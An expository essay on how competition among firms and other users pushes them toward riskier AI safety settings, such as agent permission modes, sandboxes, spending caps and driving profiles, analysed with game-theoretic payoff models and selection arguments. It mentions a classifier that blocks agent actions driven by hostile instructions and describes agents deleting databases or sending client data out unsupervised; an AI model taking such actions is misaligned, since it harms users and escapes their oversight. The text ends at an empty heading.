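# Competition among users and the choice of AI safety settings

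## What users can set, and what it means to compete

People and firms that use AI systems can often decide how cautiously those systems operate. A coding agent, for example, is an AI program that edits files, runs commands and carries a programming task through many steps. A software firm can require its agent to ask an engineer before each command, but work then stops until someone answers. Suppose a rival firm bids for the same clients and lets its agent run without asking. The rival may deliver sooner, but it runs a greater risk that the agent will delete a database or send client data to the wrong place before anyone notices. The first firm then has a reason to drop its own requirement, even if engineers at both firms think asking is the better practice.

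It is uncertain how much sooner the rival delivers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), business customers whose agents work without routine questions ship about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes that a team reviews and merges). Anthropic develops and sells Claude Code, the coding agent these customers use. The customers also chose the setting themselves, so part of the difference may come from the kind of team that chooses it.

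The software firm in this example is a user, meaning the person or firm that sets up an AI system and puts it to work, not the company that developed it. The rule about asking is a safety setting, an option the user chooses that trades speed, reach or output against the chance or size of harm. The cautious setting is the choice people believe is less risky, and the aggressive setting is the choice they believe is riskier. That belief can be wrong, so anyone judging a real market has to check it.

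### The settings in use in late 2026

A permission mode determines which actions an agent may take without asking its user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists several for Claude Code. In Manual mode the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another mode lets it edit files in the working folder without asking, and the engineer reads the changes afterwards. In plan mode the agent researches the task and writes a proposal, and it normally edits nothing until the engineer approves. Auto mode replaces the engineer's approval with a classifier, a second AI model that reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request or look like the result of hostile instructions. A bypass mode skips nearly all checks. A rival whose agent "does not ask" may therefore be using an automatic check or hardly any check, which carry very different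 risks.

Auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in Anthropic's testing, although most people would call Manual mode the more cautious choice. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were working in a test environment with no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to judge how cautious a setting is by how many questions the agent asks.

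An agent's access to data and tools can be set separately from when it must ask permission. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls for its coding agent, Codex. A sandbox, enforced by the computer's operating system, limits what the agent can access, and an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex can write only in the current project folder and has no network access, and it asks before going beyond either limit. A firm can tell Codex never to ask and still restrict it to reading files. The quickest way to end interruptions, however, is to remove both the sandbox and the approvals, which OpenAI labels dangerous and does not recommend.

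Spending limits are a similar setting for agents that buy things. According to VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card*, Visa's customers can cap what an agent spends, restrict it to certain kinds of merchant and require real-time approval for some transactions. CoinGecko reports that Visa's early rollout sends the cardholder a notification to approve each purchase, while Mastercard's customers agree on the scope at the start, such as groceries only or a monthly cap, and the agent then buys within it. Trading firms make a comparable choice when they cap the orders an algorithm may send.

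Human review of output comes after the agent has acted. OpenAI advises Codex users to test the agent's changes, read them line by line and record decisions, as they would with a colleague's work. Some firms have moved most of their checking to this stage. Anthropic describes one customer, Nuro, that runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has its engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. Late review can catch bad code before it reaches customers, but it cannot recover data that the agent has already sent out.

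Driving profiles give car users the same kind of choice. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five profiles for the company's driver-assistance system, from Sloth, which stays under the speed limit, through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max, which drives fastest and changes lanes most often. Drivers could also set a maximum speed until Tesla removed that option in 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), reported in August 2026 that the company had no plan to bring it back. The driver still pays the fine if the car speeds. Owners also complained that the profiles change between software updates, so a user can keep the same setting and end up with a different level of risk. Some found Standard too fast, while others found Mad Max driving below the limit.

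Control over these settings falls to different people.

| Setting | Vendor's default | Administrator | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission mode (Claude Code) | Auto mode in most interactive sessions | Can fix the starting mode or turn auto mode off | Can switch modes during a session |
| Access to data and tools (Codex) | Project folder only, network off | Can restrict sandbox modes and network destinations | Can widen access within those restrictions |
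| Spending limits (Visa, Mastercard) | Approval of each purchase in Visa's early rollout; scope agreed in advance with Mastercard | None for a personal card | Sets caps and permitted merchants |
| Human review of output | None; vendors only advise | Sets the firm's review policy | Decides how closely to read |
| Driving profile (Tesla) | Sloth | None for a private car | Can change profile at any time |

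Administrators can set stricter limits than the vendor does. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company's own staff may run Codex only inside the sandbox, and that the agent needs approval before it contacts an unfamiliar internet domain. Vendors also vary the default by customer. Claude Code starts in Manual mode for organisations configured for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, unless someone there chooses otherwise.

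These layers complicate any claim about competition. If a thousand firms run their agents in auto mode, some will have chosen it to keep up with rivals, some will never have opened the settings menu, and in others an engineer will have switched to it just to stop the interruptions. Pressure from rivals falls on whoever is responsible for lost business, who may not be the person who picks the setting.

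### Hockey helmets and the prisoner's dilemma

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed the general problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He began with a *Newsweek* report on why professional hockey players didn't wear helmets, even after a stick had gravely injured one of them, Teddy Green. One player told the magazine that going without was foolish, and that he did it "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. Another player, Don Awrey, was so shaken by Green's injury that he announced he would start wearing a helmet whatever people said, but Schelling noted that anyone watching the games on Boston television could see that he had not.

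In the better-known version of the story, reported in Taipei Times (2005), players left to themselves skate without helmets, but in secret ballots they almost always favour a rule requiring them. Schelling's 1973 article contains only the player's prediction, not a ballot, but it raises the same puzzle of why people would vote to be forced to do something they are already free to do.

The answer begins with externalities, the effects of one person's choice on how things turn out for someone else. Many players believed that a helmet would slow them down. If they were right, a player who took his off gained an edge at his opponents' expense. He weighed that edge against the danger to his head, but didn't consider the effect on everyone else's chances.

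When a choice that benefits one user harms the others, the result can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by being aggressive whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all were cautious. This can happen to the two software firms. Suppose both firms' agents ask before each command, the clients are evenly divided and accidents are rare. If one firm drops the questions, it wins clients from the other, and those clients may be worth more to it than the extra accidents cost. The other firm is now losing business, so it drops the questions too. Neither is then faster than its rival, so the clients divide evenly again, but both firms have the extra accidents. Neither can go back alone without losing clients. This assumes that the extra speed doesn't bring in enough additional work to cover the cost of the accidents. If it does, both firms are better off aggressive and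 there is no dilemma.

With more than two players, Schelling defines *k* as the size of the smallest group that gains by being cautious together even though everyone outside it stays aggressive. If *k* is small, a handful of firms could profit from a pact, although the firms that stayed out would profit more. If *k* equals the whole population, only an agreement that covers everyone would benefit its members. Schelling also notes that the best total result may not require everyone to be cautious. In a vaccination programme, for example, the side effects for the last few people vaccinated may outweigh the protection they add.

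Schelling never calls the helmet case a prisoner's dilemma, and the players' reasons do not all fit one. A player who thinks a helmet slows him down has a reason to go without one however many others wear theirs, while a player who fears ridicule has that reason only while most of the others go without. If the main reason is fear of ridicule, hockey is closer to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do. Everyone wearing a helmet and no one wearing one can then both last. Schelling's analysis gives the two cases different remedies. In a coordination game, getting people to switch together can be enough, because nobody then wants to go back. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone is still tempted to go back, so the agreement needs enforcement.

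Software firms could be in either position. A firm may stop its agent from asking permission because it loses bids to firms that deliver faster, or because clients now see asking as a sign that a firm is old-fashioned. The second reason would disappear if most firms' agents asked. A rule can also change how people judge someone for being cautious. Schelling observed that people may see wearing a helmet by choice as cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

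### Rivalry between users, and the question to ask about it

Users compete over a safety setting when one user's aggressive choice takes clients, sales, orders or advertising space from others. An externality alone is not competition. A commuter who selects Mad Max may put other drivers at risk but wins no customers from them, so they have no commercial reason to copy the choice. Two delivery companies that promise the fastest service would be competing, because an aggressive setting could win one of them the other's customers.

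This rivalry is also distinct from the race between the companies that develop AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In the model, spreading the same industry resources over more firms shifts effort towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, infers that developers may sincerely favour common rules, because such rules ease the pressure to cut safety to keep up.

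Users face similar competitive pressure after developers have finished a model. Two firms can rent the same model, with the same safety training, and differ only in what they let it do unsupervised. A more careful developer would make accidents rarer for both firms, but a firm that doesn't wait for approval would still gain an advantage over one that does.

The question for any particular market is whether users who choose aggressive settings would accept a rule requiring everyone to be cautious. The question is about aggressive users because cautious ones have an obvious motive to accept a rule that slows their rivals and requires little change from them. The rule has to bind everyone because a firm's refusal to be cautious alone doesn't show whether it would want the whole market to be cautious. Hockey players, for example, declined to wear helmets individually but, by the usual account,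 voted for a rule requiring all players to wear them.

If the aggressive users would say yes, competition is keeping them at a setting they would rather leave. If they would say no, the setting may be worth its risks to them, or most of the harm may fall on people outside the market. In that last case a rule can still be justified, but only by the harm to outsiders, since the users are content. A yes does not by itself justify a rule either. Schelling warned that the people who would gain from acting together can be racketeers, or conspirators organising a monopoly. Software firms that all agreed to work slowly might be pleased with the arrangement, but their clients might have good reason to object.

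## How to test whether rivalry leaves users worse off

Four quantities mainly determine whether the aggressive users in a market would accept a rule that binds everyone. They are how much an aggressive setting adds to a user's output, how much business it takes from rivals, how much the user loses from its accidents, and how much it harms other users. Rough figures for these are enough to work out whether two competing users are in a prisoner's dilemma, are better off being aggressive, or have no reason to be aggressive.

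### The payoffs for two users

In this example, two software firms, A and B, each earn 10 (in any unit) when both use the cautious setting. The real gain, *r*, is what the aggressive setting adds to a firm's output without taking anything from its rival, such as the hours engineers no longer spend approving commands. The transfer, *t*, is the business the firm wins from its rival by using the aggressive setting. The firm's own expected loss, *h*, is the average cost to it of accidents the setting causes. Spillover harm, *e*, is the average cost to the other firm apart from lost business, for example when an unsupervised agent overloads a server that both firms rent.

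If A switches to the aggressive setting and B doesn't, A makes a real gain *r* and takes a transfer *t* from B, but bears the loss *h* from its own accidents. B loses *t* and suffers a spillover *e* from A. If B then switches too, the transfers cancel. Each firm keeps its real gain, bears the loss from its own accidents and suffers the other's spillover.

| | B is cautious | B is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
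| A is cautious: A earns | 10 | 10 − t − e |
| A is aggressive: A earns | 10 + r + t − h | 10 + r − h − e |

While B is cautious, switching to the aggressive setting changes A's earnings by r + t − h. While B is aggressive, switching takes A from 10 − t − e to 10 + r − h − e, and the difference is again r + t − h. The spillover harm, e, cancels because A suffers it from B either way. So if r + t > h, each firm earns more with the aggressive setting whatever its rival does. When both are aggressive, each earns 10 + r − h − e, which is less than the original 10 if r < h + e.

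The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma when both conditions hold, that is, when *r* lies between h − t and h + e. This range has width t + e, so it would disappear if an aggressive setting took no business from rivals and did them no harm. The best setting for each firm would then also be the best for the pair.

Rivalry explains only part of the range. Suppose A could not win any business from B, so that *t* were zero. If *r* is less than *h*, A would then stay cautious, so in that part of the range the prospect of winning business makes A aggressive. If *r* is greater than *h*, A would be aggressive anyway, and the problem is the harm it does to B. With h = 2, t = 1 and e = 1, the outcomes are as follows.

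| Real gain | What each firm does | Result for the two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Stays cautious | No loss |
| 1 to 2 | Turns aggressive to win business | Both worse off because of rivalry |
| 2 to 3 | Would be aggressive even with no business to win | Both worse off because of spillover harm |
| Above 3 | Turns aggressive | Both better off |

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models a dilemma in which no one takes customers from anyone else. People who accept an AI system's answers without checking them save effort, but if most people do so, the quality of shared knowledge falls for everyone. Easing competition would not help with a problem like this, and Hila looks instead to communication among users and to norms set by institutions.

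### Three cases

The next table leaves out spillover harm (e = 0) and fixes the loss from accidents at h = 2, so only the real gain and the transfer vary.

| r | t | Aggressive firm, cautious rival | Cautious firm, aggressive rival | Each firm, both aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 7 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9 |

With r = 1 and t = 3, the firms are in a dilemma. Either can go from 10 to 12 by switching alone, and a firm that stays cautious while the other switches falls to 7, so both switch and end up with 9.

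With r = 3 and t = 3, a firm's earnings still fall to 7 if it stays cautious, so its managers could truthfully say that competition forced them to switch. But each firm earns 11 when both switch, and a rule requiring caution would reduce each firm's earnings by 1, so there is no problem to correct unless the setting hurts people outside the market.

With r = 1 and t = 0.5, a firm that switches alone lowers its payoff from 10 to 9.5, because its losses from accidents exceed its gains from extra output and business taken from rivals. Firms therefore stay cautious even without a rule.

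A manager would find it hard to tell the dilemma from the case where aggression is good for both firms, because in both cases a firm gains by switching and loses 3 by holding out. The cases differ only in the real gain, which is also what firms most easily misjudge.

### When an aggressive setting also protects the user

In the cases so far, a firm suffers its rival's spillover harm whichever setting it chooses. But sometimes the aggressive setting also protects the firm that adopts it. Suppose that A and B order parts through the same supplier's website, and that A lets its agent send unlimited requests, which slows the site down. B's staff approve each order by hand, and their sessions time out before the orders go through. If B also let its agent run unattended, the agent would try again, and B would lose nothing. Defensive adoption means taking up a practice mainly to avoid the harm done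 by others who have already taken it up.

Shielding removes *e* from the payoff when both firms are aggressive, leaving 10 + r − h. With r = 1, h = 2, e = 3 and t = 0, each firm earns 10 if both are cautious and 9 if both are aggressive. Neither firm gains by switching alone, because its payoff would fall from 10 to 9 in a cautious market and from 9 to 7 in an aggressive one. This is a coordination game, and the firms may stay aggressive for years even though both would earn more if both were cautious.

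Schelling points out that someone may want to carry a weapon if everybody else does, but not otherwise. He adds that when weapons are concealed, people have to guess how many others are armed, and that reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody can enforce a ban. Permission modes are about as easy to conceal. A firm can't see whether its rival's agents ask before acting, so it may be defending itself against a practice that most of the market has already dropped.

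An agreement to be cautious needs enforcement in a dilemma, but in a coordination game the firms only need to switch together. In the dilemma with r = 1 and t = 3, each firm can still gain 2 by breaking the agreement, so a penalty, an enforceable contract or liability that raises *h* has to remove that gain for as long as the agreement lasts. In the coordination game, a firm that breaks the agreement loses 1. The hard part is switching, because the first firm to move drops from 9 to 7 if the other doesn't follow. Schelling notes that where people choose only once, communication may be enough, because each needs only to expect that the others will choose the same way.

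In a larger market, enough firms have to become cautious together. Suppose the harm to a cautious firm grows in proportion to the share of firms that are aggressive, up to the full 3. An aggressive firm still earns 9, and a cautious firm earns more than that only when fewer than a third of firms are aggressive. If a trade association persuaded half the market to be cautious, its members would drift back to being aggressive. If it persuaded three quarters, the remaining firms would have reason to become cautious too.

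A fairly small transfer can put the firms back in a prisoner's dilemma. With t = 1.5 added to the same figures, a firm that turns aggressive alone earns 10.5.

### Estimating the four quantities

When one firm switches and its rivals stay cautious, its earnings change by r + t − h. When every firm switches, each firm's earnings change by r − h − e, unless the setting also shields the firms that use it. The difference, t + e, is the firm's total effect on its rivals. Whole markets rarely switch at once, so most estimates have to come from narrower comparisons.

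The real gain is easiest to measure on work that nobody is competing for. A software firm could time similar maintenance jobs on its own systems, with and without approval requests. Its sales figures would be a poor guide because they mix the real gain with the transfer. The same problem may affect the figure of 25% more pull requests from Claude Code customers whose agents skip routine questions, since those customers may have won some of the extra work from slower firms.

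Mistaking a transfer for a real gain can lead to very large errors. In 2006 India changed the rules on which small firms could receive subsidies, and sales at the newly eligible firms grew by roughly 35%. Rotemberg (2019), in *Equilibrium Effects of Firm Subsidies*, also found that in products with little international trade, competitors lost almost as much as the subsidised firms gained. In products with more trade, competitors lost little, presumably because much of the extra business came from abroad. Productivity across the economy rose by only about 1–2%. An evaluator who surveyed only the subsidised firms would have missed the competitors' losses.

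The obvious evidence of the transfer is a firm's record of lost bids and the reasons clients gave. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) sets out a statistical alternative. Among the firms least exposed to AI, it compares those whose rivals in the same industry and province are highly exposed with those whose rivals are not. If the first group does worse, the rivals have probably taken some of its business. The paper tests this method on simulated data for 20,000 firms, so it does not yet provide an estimate for real firms. To apply the method to safety settings, a researcher would need to know which settings the rivals use. The result would also combine t and e, because a cautious firm loses both.

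A firm may copy a rival's setting because it has learned from the rival that the setting works, not because it fears losing business. Such learning raises the firm's own estimate of *r* and harms nobody. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms and gave a random half of them accurate figures on how many competitors used AI and robots. Most firms had guessed far too low. Seeing the figures raised the share planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, although the experiment could not rule out a modest one. The effect on robots was, if anything, larger in concentrated markets, where Cullen and colleagues expected competition to matter less, so they infer that learning explains part of it. The differences between markets were too imprecise to show how much.

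A firm's expected loss is hard to estimate because serious accidents are rare. A firm that has run its agent 300 times without one still can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, an accident rate of about 1%. If a single accident costs as much as 100 runs earn, that rate would wipe out the firm's earnings. Pooled records from many firms are therefore much more useful than one firm's good experience. Only the extra accidents compared with the cautious setting count, and these may be fewer than people assume. Anthropic's paid testers let through most of the dangerous commands that its automatic check blocked, so *h* could be negative for some firms that stop asking engineers for approval.

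Spillovers can be negative too, meaning that one firm's choice helps the others. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, reports that when one bank adopted AI, productivity rose at the banks connected to it. It attributes this to early adopters developing standards others can use, training workers others can hire, and giving vendors a reason to improve their products. The productivity gain is a net result, so some banks may have lost customers while gaining know-how. The study also concerns whether banks use AI, not which safety settings they choose. A bank might learn a lot from a rival's AI project and still suffer if the rival lets its agents act without oversight.

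### What a vote on a binding rule reveals

Users often say they would like to be more cautious, but this does not prove that they face a prisoner's dilemma. A firm can say it without committing to anything, and may only mean that its rivals should be more careful. Its current setting and its vote on a binding rule are better evidence when taken together. By choosing the aggressive setting, a firm indicates that it expects *r* + *t* to exceed *h*. By voting to make everyone cautious, it indicates that it expects *r* to be less than *h* + *e*. These are the two conditions for a prisoner's dilemma.

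Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, observed both kinds of answer in experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers. Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers used AI. One parent in a hundred then received either the subscription or a random sum of money, whichever the parent had valued more, so parents had a reason to answer truthfully. Willingness to pay rose by more than 60% as the share of other teenagers using AI rose from 20% to 80%.

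In the main experiment, some parents also read about a field study in which students who had unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning without it. These parents came to think worse of AI's effect on skills but were still willing to pay about as much for it. However, 57% of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the parents who hadn't read about the study. Measuring only willingness to pay would have missed this difference.

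Bursztyn and colleagues compare the parents' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, but some of their results look more like a coordination game. In the simple dilemma, the advantage of being aggressive is r + t − h however many others are aggressive, so parents' willingness to pay should not have risen with other teenagers' use, but it did. A majority of the 200 parents in a follow-up survey also said they wouldn't let their child use AI if the child's peers didn't. If that is true, a school that persuaded every family to stop might need little enforcement. A vote alone can't show which game users are in, because those stuck in the worse outcome of either would vote for the rule. It helps to also ask them whether they would stay cautious if everyone else did and nobody was checking.

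However, the question about a ban was hypothetical and covered all use of AI by students, which is very different from a choice between two settings. Even among parents who had read the warning, 43% did not want the ban.

Votes can also split because users differ. With r = 1, h = 2 and e = 0 as before, A's aggressive setting might win 3 from B while B's wins only 1.5 from A, perhaps because A has better engineers. Each firm still gains by being aggressive, whatever the other does. When both are aggressive, A earns 10.5 and B earns 7.5. A would vote against a rule even though the firms' combined earnings have fallen from 20 to 18, so a regulator who required unanimity would not impose one.

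A rule that every firm votes for may still leave clients worse off. If competition forces firms to pass their time savings on to clients as lower prices, the firms' own *r* is close to zero no matter how much work the setting saves. They would then vote for caution to keep their prices up.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. The two-user model assumes firms have some idea of the risk. When nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, a firm may hold back, hoping a rival will try it first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) analyse this problem for two companies that develop AI in *AI Safety and Competition*. A user deciding whether to try a new setting is in a similar position.

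In their model, each company can deploy its technology now or spend the first of two periods testing it privately. The tests never flag a safe technology, but they can miss an unsafe one. If a company deploys now, everyone knows by the end of the first period whether the technology is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe one without further harm. A company whose technology causes an accident pays for only part of the damage. If the technology is safe, the company that deployed first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters. For most of the analysis, Choi and colleagues also assume that deploying now loses money on average in the first period, because otherwise the two companies would never have a joint reason to wait.

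If the tests are perfect, neither company learns anything extra by deploying early, and their joint profit is highest if both wait. Each company weighs the expected value of a head start against the expected first-period loss from deploying alone. If the head start is worth more than the loss, each deploys early whatever the other does, which produces a race to the bottom. If it is worth between half the loss and the full loss, they face a coordination game, because companies that deploy together split the market and each bears only half the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute a race in that range to fear of missing out. If the head start is worth less than half the loss, both wait.

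Similar technology makes a race more likely because a head start matters only if the rival's technology also turns out to be safe. Suppose each technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and an accident costs a company as much as it would have earned in one period from a safe technology. The expected loss from deploying alone is then 10% of that profit. Suppose also that the company that deploys first keeps 73% of the market, which is 23 points more than an equal share, and that both periods count equally. If the two technologies are unrelated, both are safe about 20% of the time. The head start is then worth 4.7% of the profit, less than the expected loss, so the companies wait. If the technologies share all their flaws, both are safe 45% of the time. The head start is then worth 10.4%, more than the expected loss, so both companies rush.

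Poor tests can reverse the problem, because a company that waits can learn from its rival's deployment. Suppose the technologies share all their flaws and have a 60% chance of being unsafe, the tests catch three quarters of unsafe technologies, and the company that deploys first keeps 60% of the market. By the model's formulas, each company earns 0.10 if both deploy early and 0.07 if neither does. If only one deploys early, it earns 0.04 and the company that waited earns 0.16. The companies are again in a prisoner's dilemma, but now each does better by waiting whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both deployed early.

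Similarity therefore makes a race more likely where the companies tend to race, and generally makes waiting more likely where they tend to wait. The waiting is excessive only by the standard of the companies' joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that society is best off when neither company deploys early, if an accident would do enough damage to the public and the two periods count equally.

Two firms that run the same vendor's model in the same permission mode share most of its flaws, so both pressures could be strong among users. Their strength depends on whether a firm that starts early keeps the clients it wins once its rival catches up, and on whether accidents become public. The theoretical model assumes that everyone learns when a technology fails. But a software firm whose agent has deleted a client's database has a strong incentive to keep quiet. If it does, its rivals learn little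 by waiting.

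## How aggressive settings spread: choice, imitation and survival

A software firm may drop its approval requests because it has lost bids to a faster rival and worked out that the requests are slowing it down. It may instead copy the most admired firm in the city, which has dropped them, without asking whether that is why the admired firm does well. Or it may keep them and lose clients every year until it closes, which makes aggressive settings more common among the remaining firms even though none of them has changed a setting.

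The two-firm model covers only the deliberate response, in which a firm weighs r + t against h, however roughly. Copying and closure are forms of selection, in which the mix of settings changes because users with some settings grow more, survive longer or attract more imitators than others. Each route leaves different evidence. Managers can explain a deliberate choice in an interview, but they may not notice that they are copying, and interviews leave out firms that have closed.

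### Practices that nobody reasoned out

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can favour a practice even if no firm understands why it works. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Before long, the only people still driving would be on that road, and an observer might call them wise. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, not make the highest possible profit.

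Alchian also considered a survey in which every business owner denies cutting staff when wages rise. Firms that happen to employ fewer workers for each unit of capital would still have lower costs, so more of them would survive, and the industry's average number of workers per unit of capital would fall as if the owners had responded. Similarly, a survey in which every software firm denies changing its agents' permissions because of rivals would not rule out an effect of competition. The vote on a binding rule has a similar weakness, because if cautious firms have been closing for years, the voters are mostly firms that did well from being aggressive.

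According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, mainstream economists value the article as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. The article gives much less support to the idea that a setting must be good because the firms using it have lasted. Alchian warned that long survival may be luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, until the early winner in each pair loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

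Firms that can't tell what causes success often copy the firms that have it. Alchian thought this was a reasonable response to uncertainty, and he noted that it also protects the person who decides. If a decision turns out badly, the manager has an excuse if it followed the usual practice and looks reckless if it didn't. Once most firms let their agents run without asking for permission, a manager who chooses that aggressive setting has this excuse. Firms also copy imperfectly. A firm may learn that a successful rival's agents never ask for permission without learning that the rival runs them in a sandbox with no network access.

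Copying can even spread a setting that no firm would choose if it knew the payoffs. In the earlier model with r = 1, t = 0.8, h = 2 and no spillover harm, if firm A turns aggressive by mistake, its earnings fall from 10 to 9.8, but firm B's fall to 9.2 because A has taken some of its clients. A now looks more successful than B, but if B copies A, both earn 9. Misleading comparisons like this are most likely in markets with few firms. If A took the same amount of business from a hundred rivals, none of them would lose much, and A would look less successful than they did.

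### How fast each route works

Differences in growth usually take a long time to change a market. Suppose aggressive firms have 10% of the business and grow by 20% a year, while cautious firms grow by 10%. The ratio of aggressive to cautious business then rises by about 9% a year (1.2 divided by 1.1). It has to rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, before aggressive firms have half the market, which takes about 25 years. If instead 5% of the remaining cautious firms switch to aggressive settings each month, aggressive firms have half the market in just under a year.

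| What changes the market | Assumption | Time for the aggressive share to go from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Aggressive firms grow 20% a year, cautious firms 10% | About 25 years |
| Growth, with a very large gap | Aggressive firms double each year, cautious firms grow 10% | Under 4 years |
| Switching at a steady rate | 5% of cautious firms switch each month | Just under a year |
| Copying | Each month a fifth of cautious firms look at one firm at random and switch if it is aggressive | About a year |

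A shift within a year or two therefore points to choice or imitation, unless the gap in growth is enormous. Such a shift doesn't necessarily result from competition, since a vendor can switch thousands of users to a new setting in a day by changing the default. Anthropic did this when it made auto mode the default in most Claude Code sessions.

The pattern of the rise also hints at its cause. If firms switch at a steady rate, the aggressive share gains 4.5 percentage points in the first month and less each month after that. If they copy each other, it gains only 1.8 points in the first month, because there are few aggressive firms to copy, and about 5 points a month as it nears half. A sudden jump that then slows suggests that many firms reacted separately to the same event, such as a new product or a price cut. A slow start that speeds up suggests copying, although it could also mean that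 the aggressive setting was improving over the same months.

Records of individual firms are better evidence of why aggressive settings spread than the market's total. If the aggressive share rose because firms changed their settings, the cause is choice or imitation. If most firms kept their settings, and the aggressive ones grew while the cautious ones shrank or closed, the cause is growth and survival. New firms should be analyzed separately, because a founder who starts with an aggressive setting may have chosen it, copied it or never looked at the settings.

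### When accidents outweigh faster growth

Accidents can cancel the growth advantage of aggressive firms, but only if the accidents are frequent enough and strike firms at different times. Suppose each aggressive firm in the example has an independent 5% chance each year of an accident that destroys it. The aggressive firms as a group then grow by 14% a year (1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14) and take about 60 years to reach half the market. At a yearly risk of about 8.3%, their growth falls to 10%, the same as the cautious firms', and at higher risks they lose market share.

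Imitation may still spread the aggressive setting. If aggressive firms face a 10% risk of closing each year, about 41% of them have closed after five years and the group has lost market share. But each survivor is about 55% larger than a cautious firm that started at the same size. A manager who looks only at firms still in business will see a strong case for the aggressive setting.

Firms that use the same model share its flaws, so one hostile instruction or faulty update might cause the same accident at every aggressive firm at once. If the chance of such a shock is 5% a year, there is a 60% chance that ten years pass without one. In that case, the aggressive share rises from 10% to about 21% over the ten years, as it would if there were no risk. Even at 10% a year, which would be high enough to reverse the aggressive firms' advantage if accidents were independent, there is a 35% chance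 of ten years without a shock. The shock will almost certainly come eventually, but by then many of the cautious firms may have switched or closed.

Most accidents damage a firm without destroying it, and in those cases its average growth can be misleading. Suppose an aggressive firm grows by 20% in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth has an accident that leaves it at 40% of its size. Its average growth is 12% a year, more than the 10% a cautious firm grows every year. But over ten years with one accident, the aggressive firm only doubles in size, while the cautious firm grows to 2.6 times its original size. The accident matters so much because growth compounds, and the good years that follow build on a smaller base.

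*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) surveys what economists have proved about which risk-takers survive, mostly among investors. In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, the trader whose way of investing gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share ends up with all the wealth. That way of investing corresponds to the Kelly rule in gambling, which sets the stakes that make a bettor's money grow fastest over many bets. Traders who take more or less risk than that eventually fall behind. Some rational investors are too cautious or too bold by this standard, and they can lose everything to people whose methods make no sense.

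The result concerns individual traders, but a practice can spread even if most of the firms using it do badly. If the accidents in the last example happen to different firms in different years, the aggressive firms as a group grow by about 12% a year, because the lucky ones expand enough to make up for the rest. The aggressive firms' share of the market then rises even though the typical aggressive firm falls behind a cautious one. If the accidents hit all the aggressive firms in the same year, the group falls behind too.

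A firm's owners may not be aiming for its survival. Blume and Easley report a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. An owner who takes profits out every year may reasonably accept a setting that is likely to destroy the firm one day, though the firm's clients and staff might disagree.

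Competition may not remove firms that misjudge the risk. Blume and Easley find that it does remove such investors when markets are complete, meaning that people can insure against or bet on every possible event. Survival then depends on how patient investors are and how accurate their beliefs are, not on their attitudes to risk. But when markets are incomplete, people with mistaken beliefs can drive out people with correct ones. In one of their cases, optimists push up the price of an asset so far that better-informed investors choose to spend more now and save less, so they gradually disappear from the market.

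Software firms are closer to the incomplete case, because they can't insure against every way an agent might fail, and a careful firm has no direct way to bet that a careless rival will have an accident. Firms that underestimate the risk may bid so low for contracts that better-informed firms see no point in expanding. The investment models don't show how often this happens, but they do show that we can't assume in general that competition will correct the error.

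### Does competition favour badly behaved AI?

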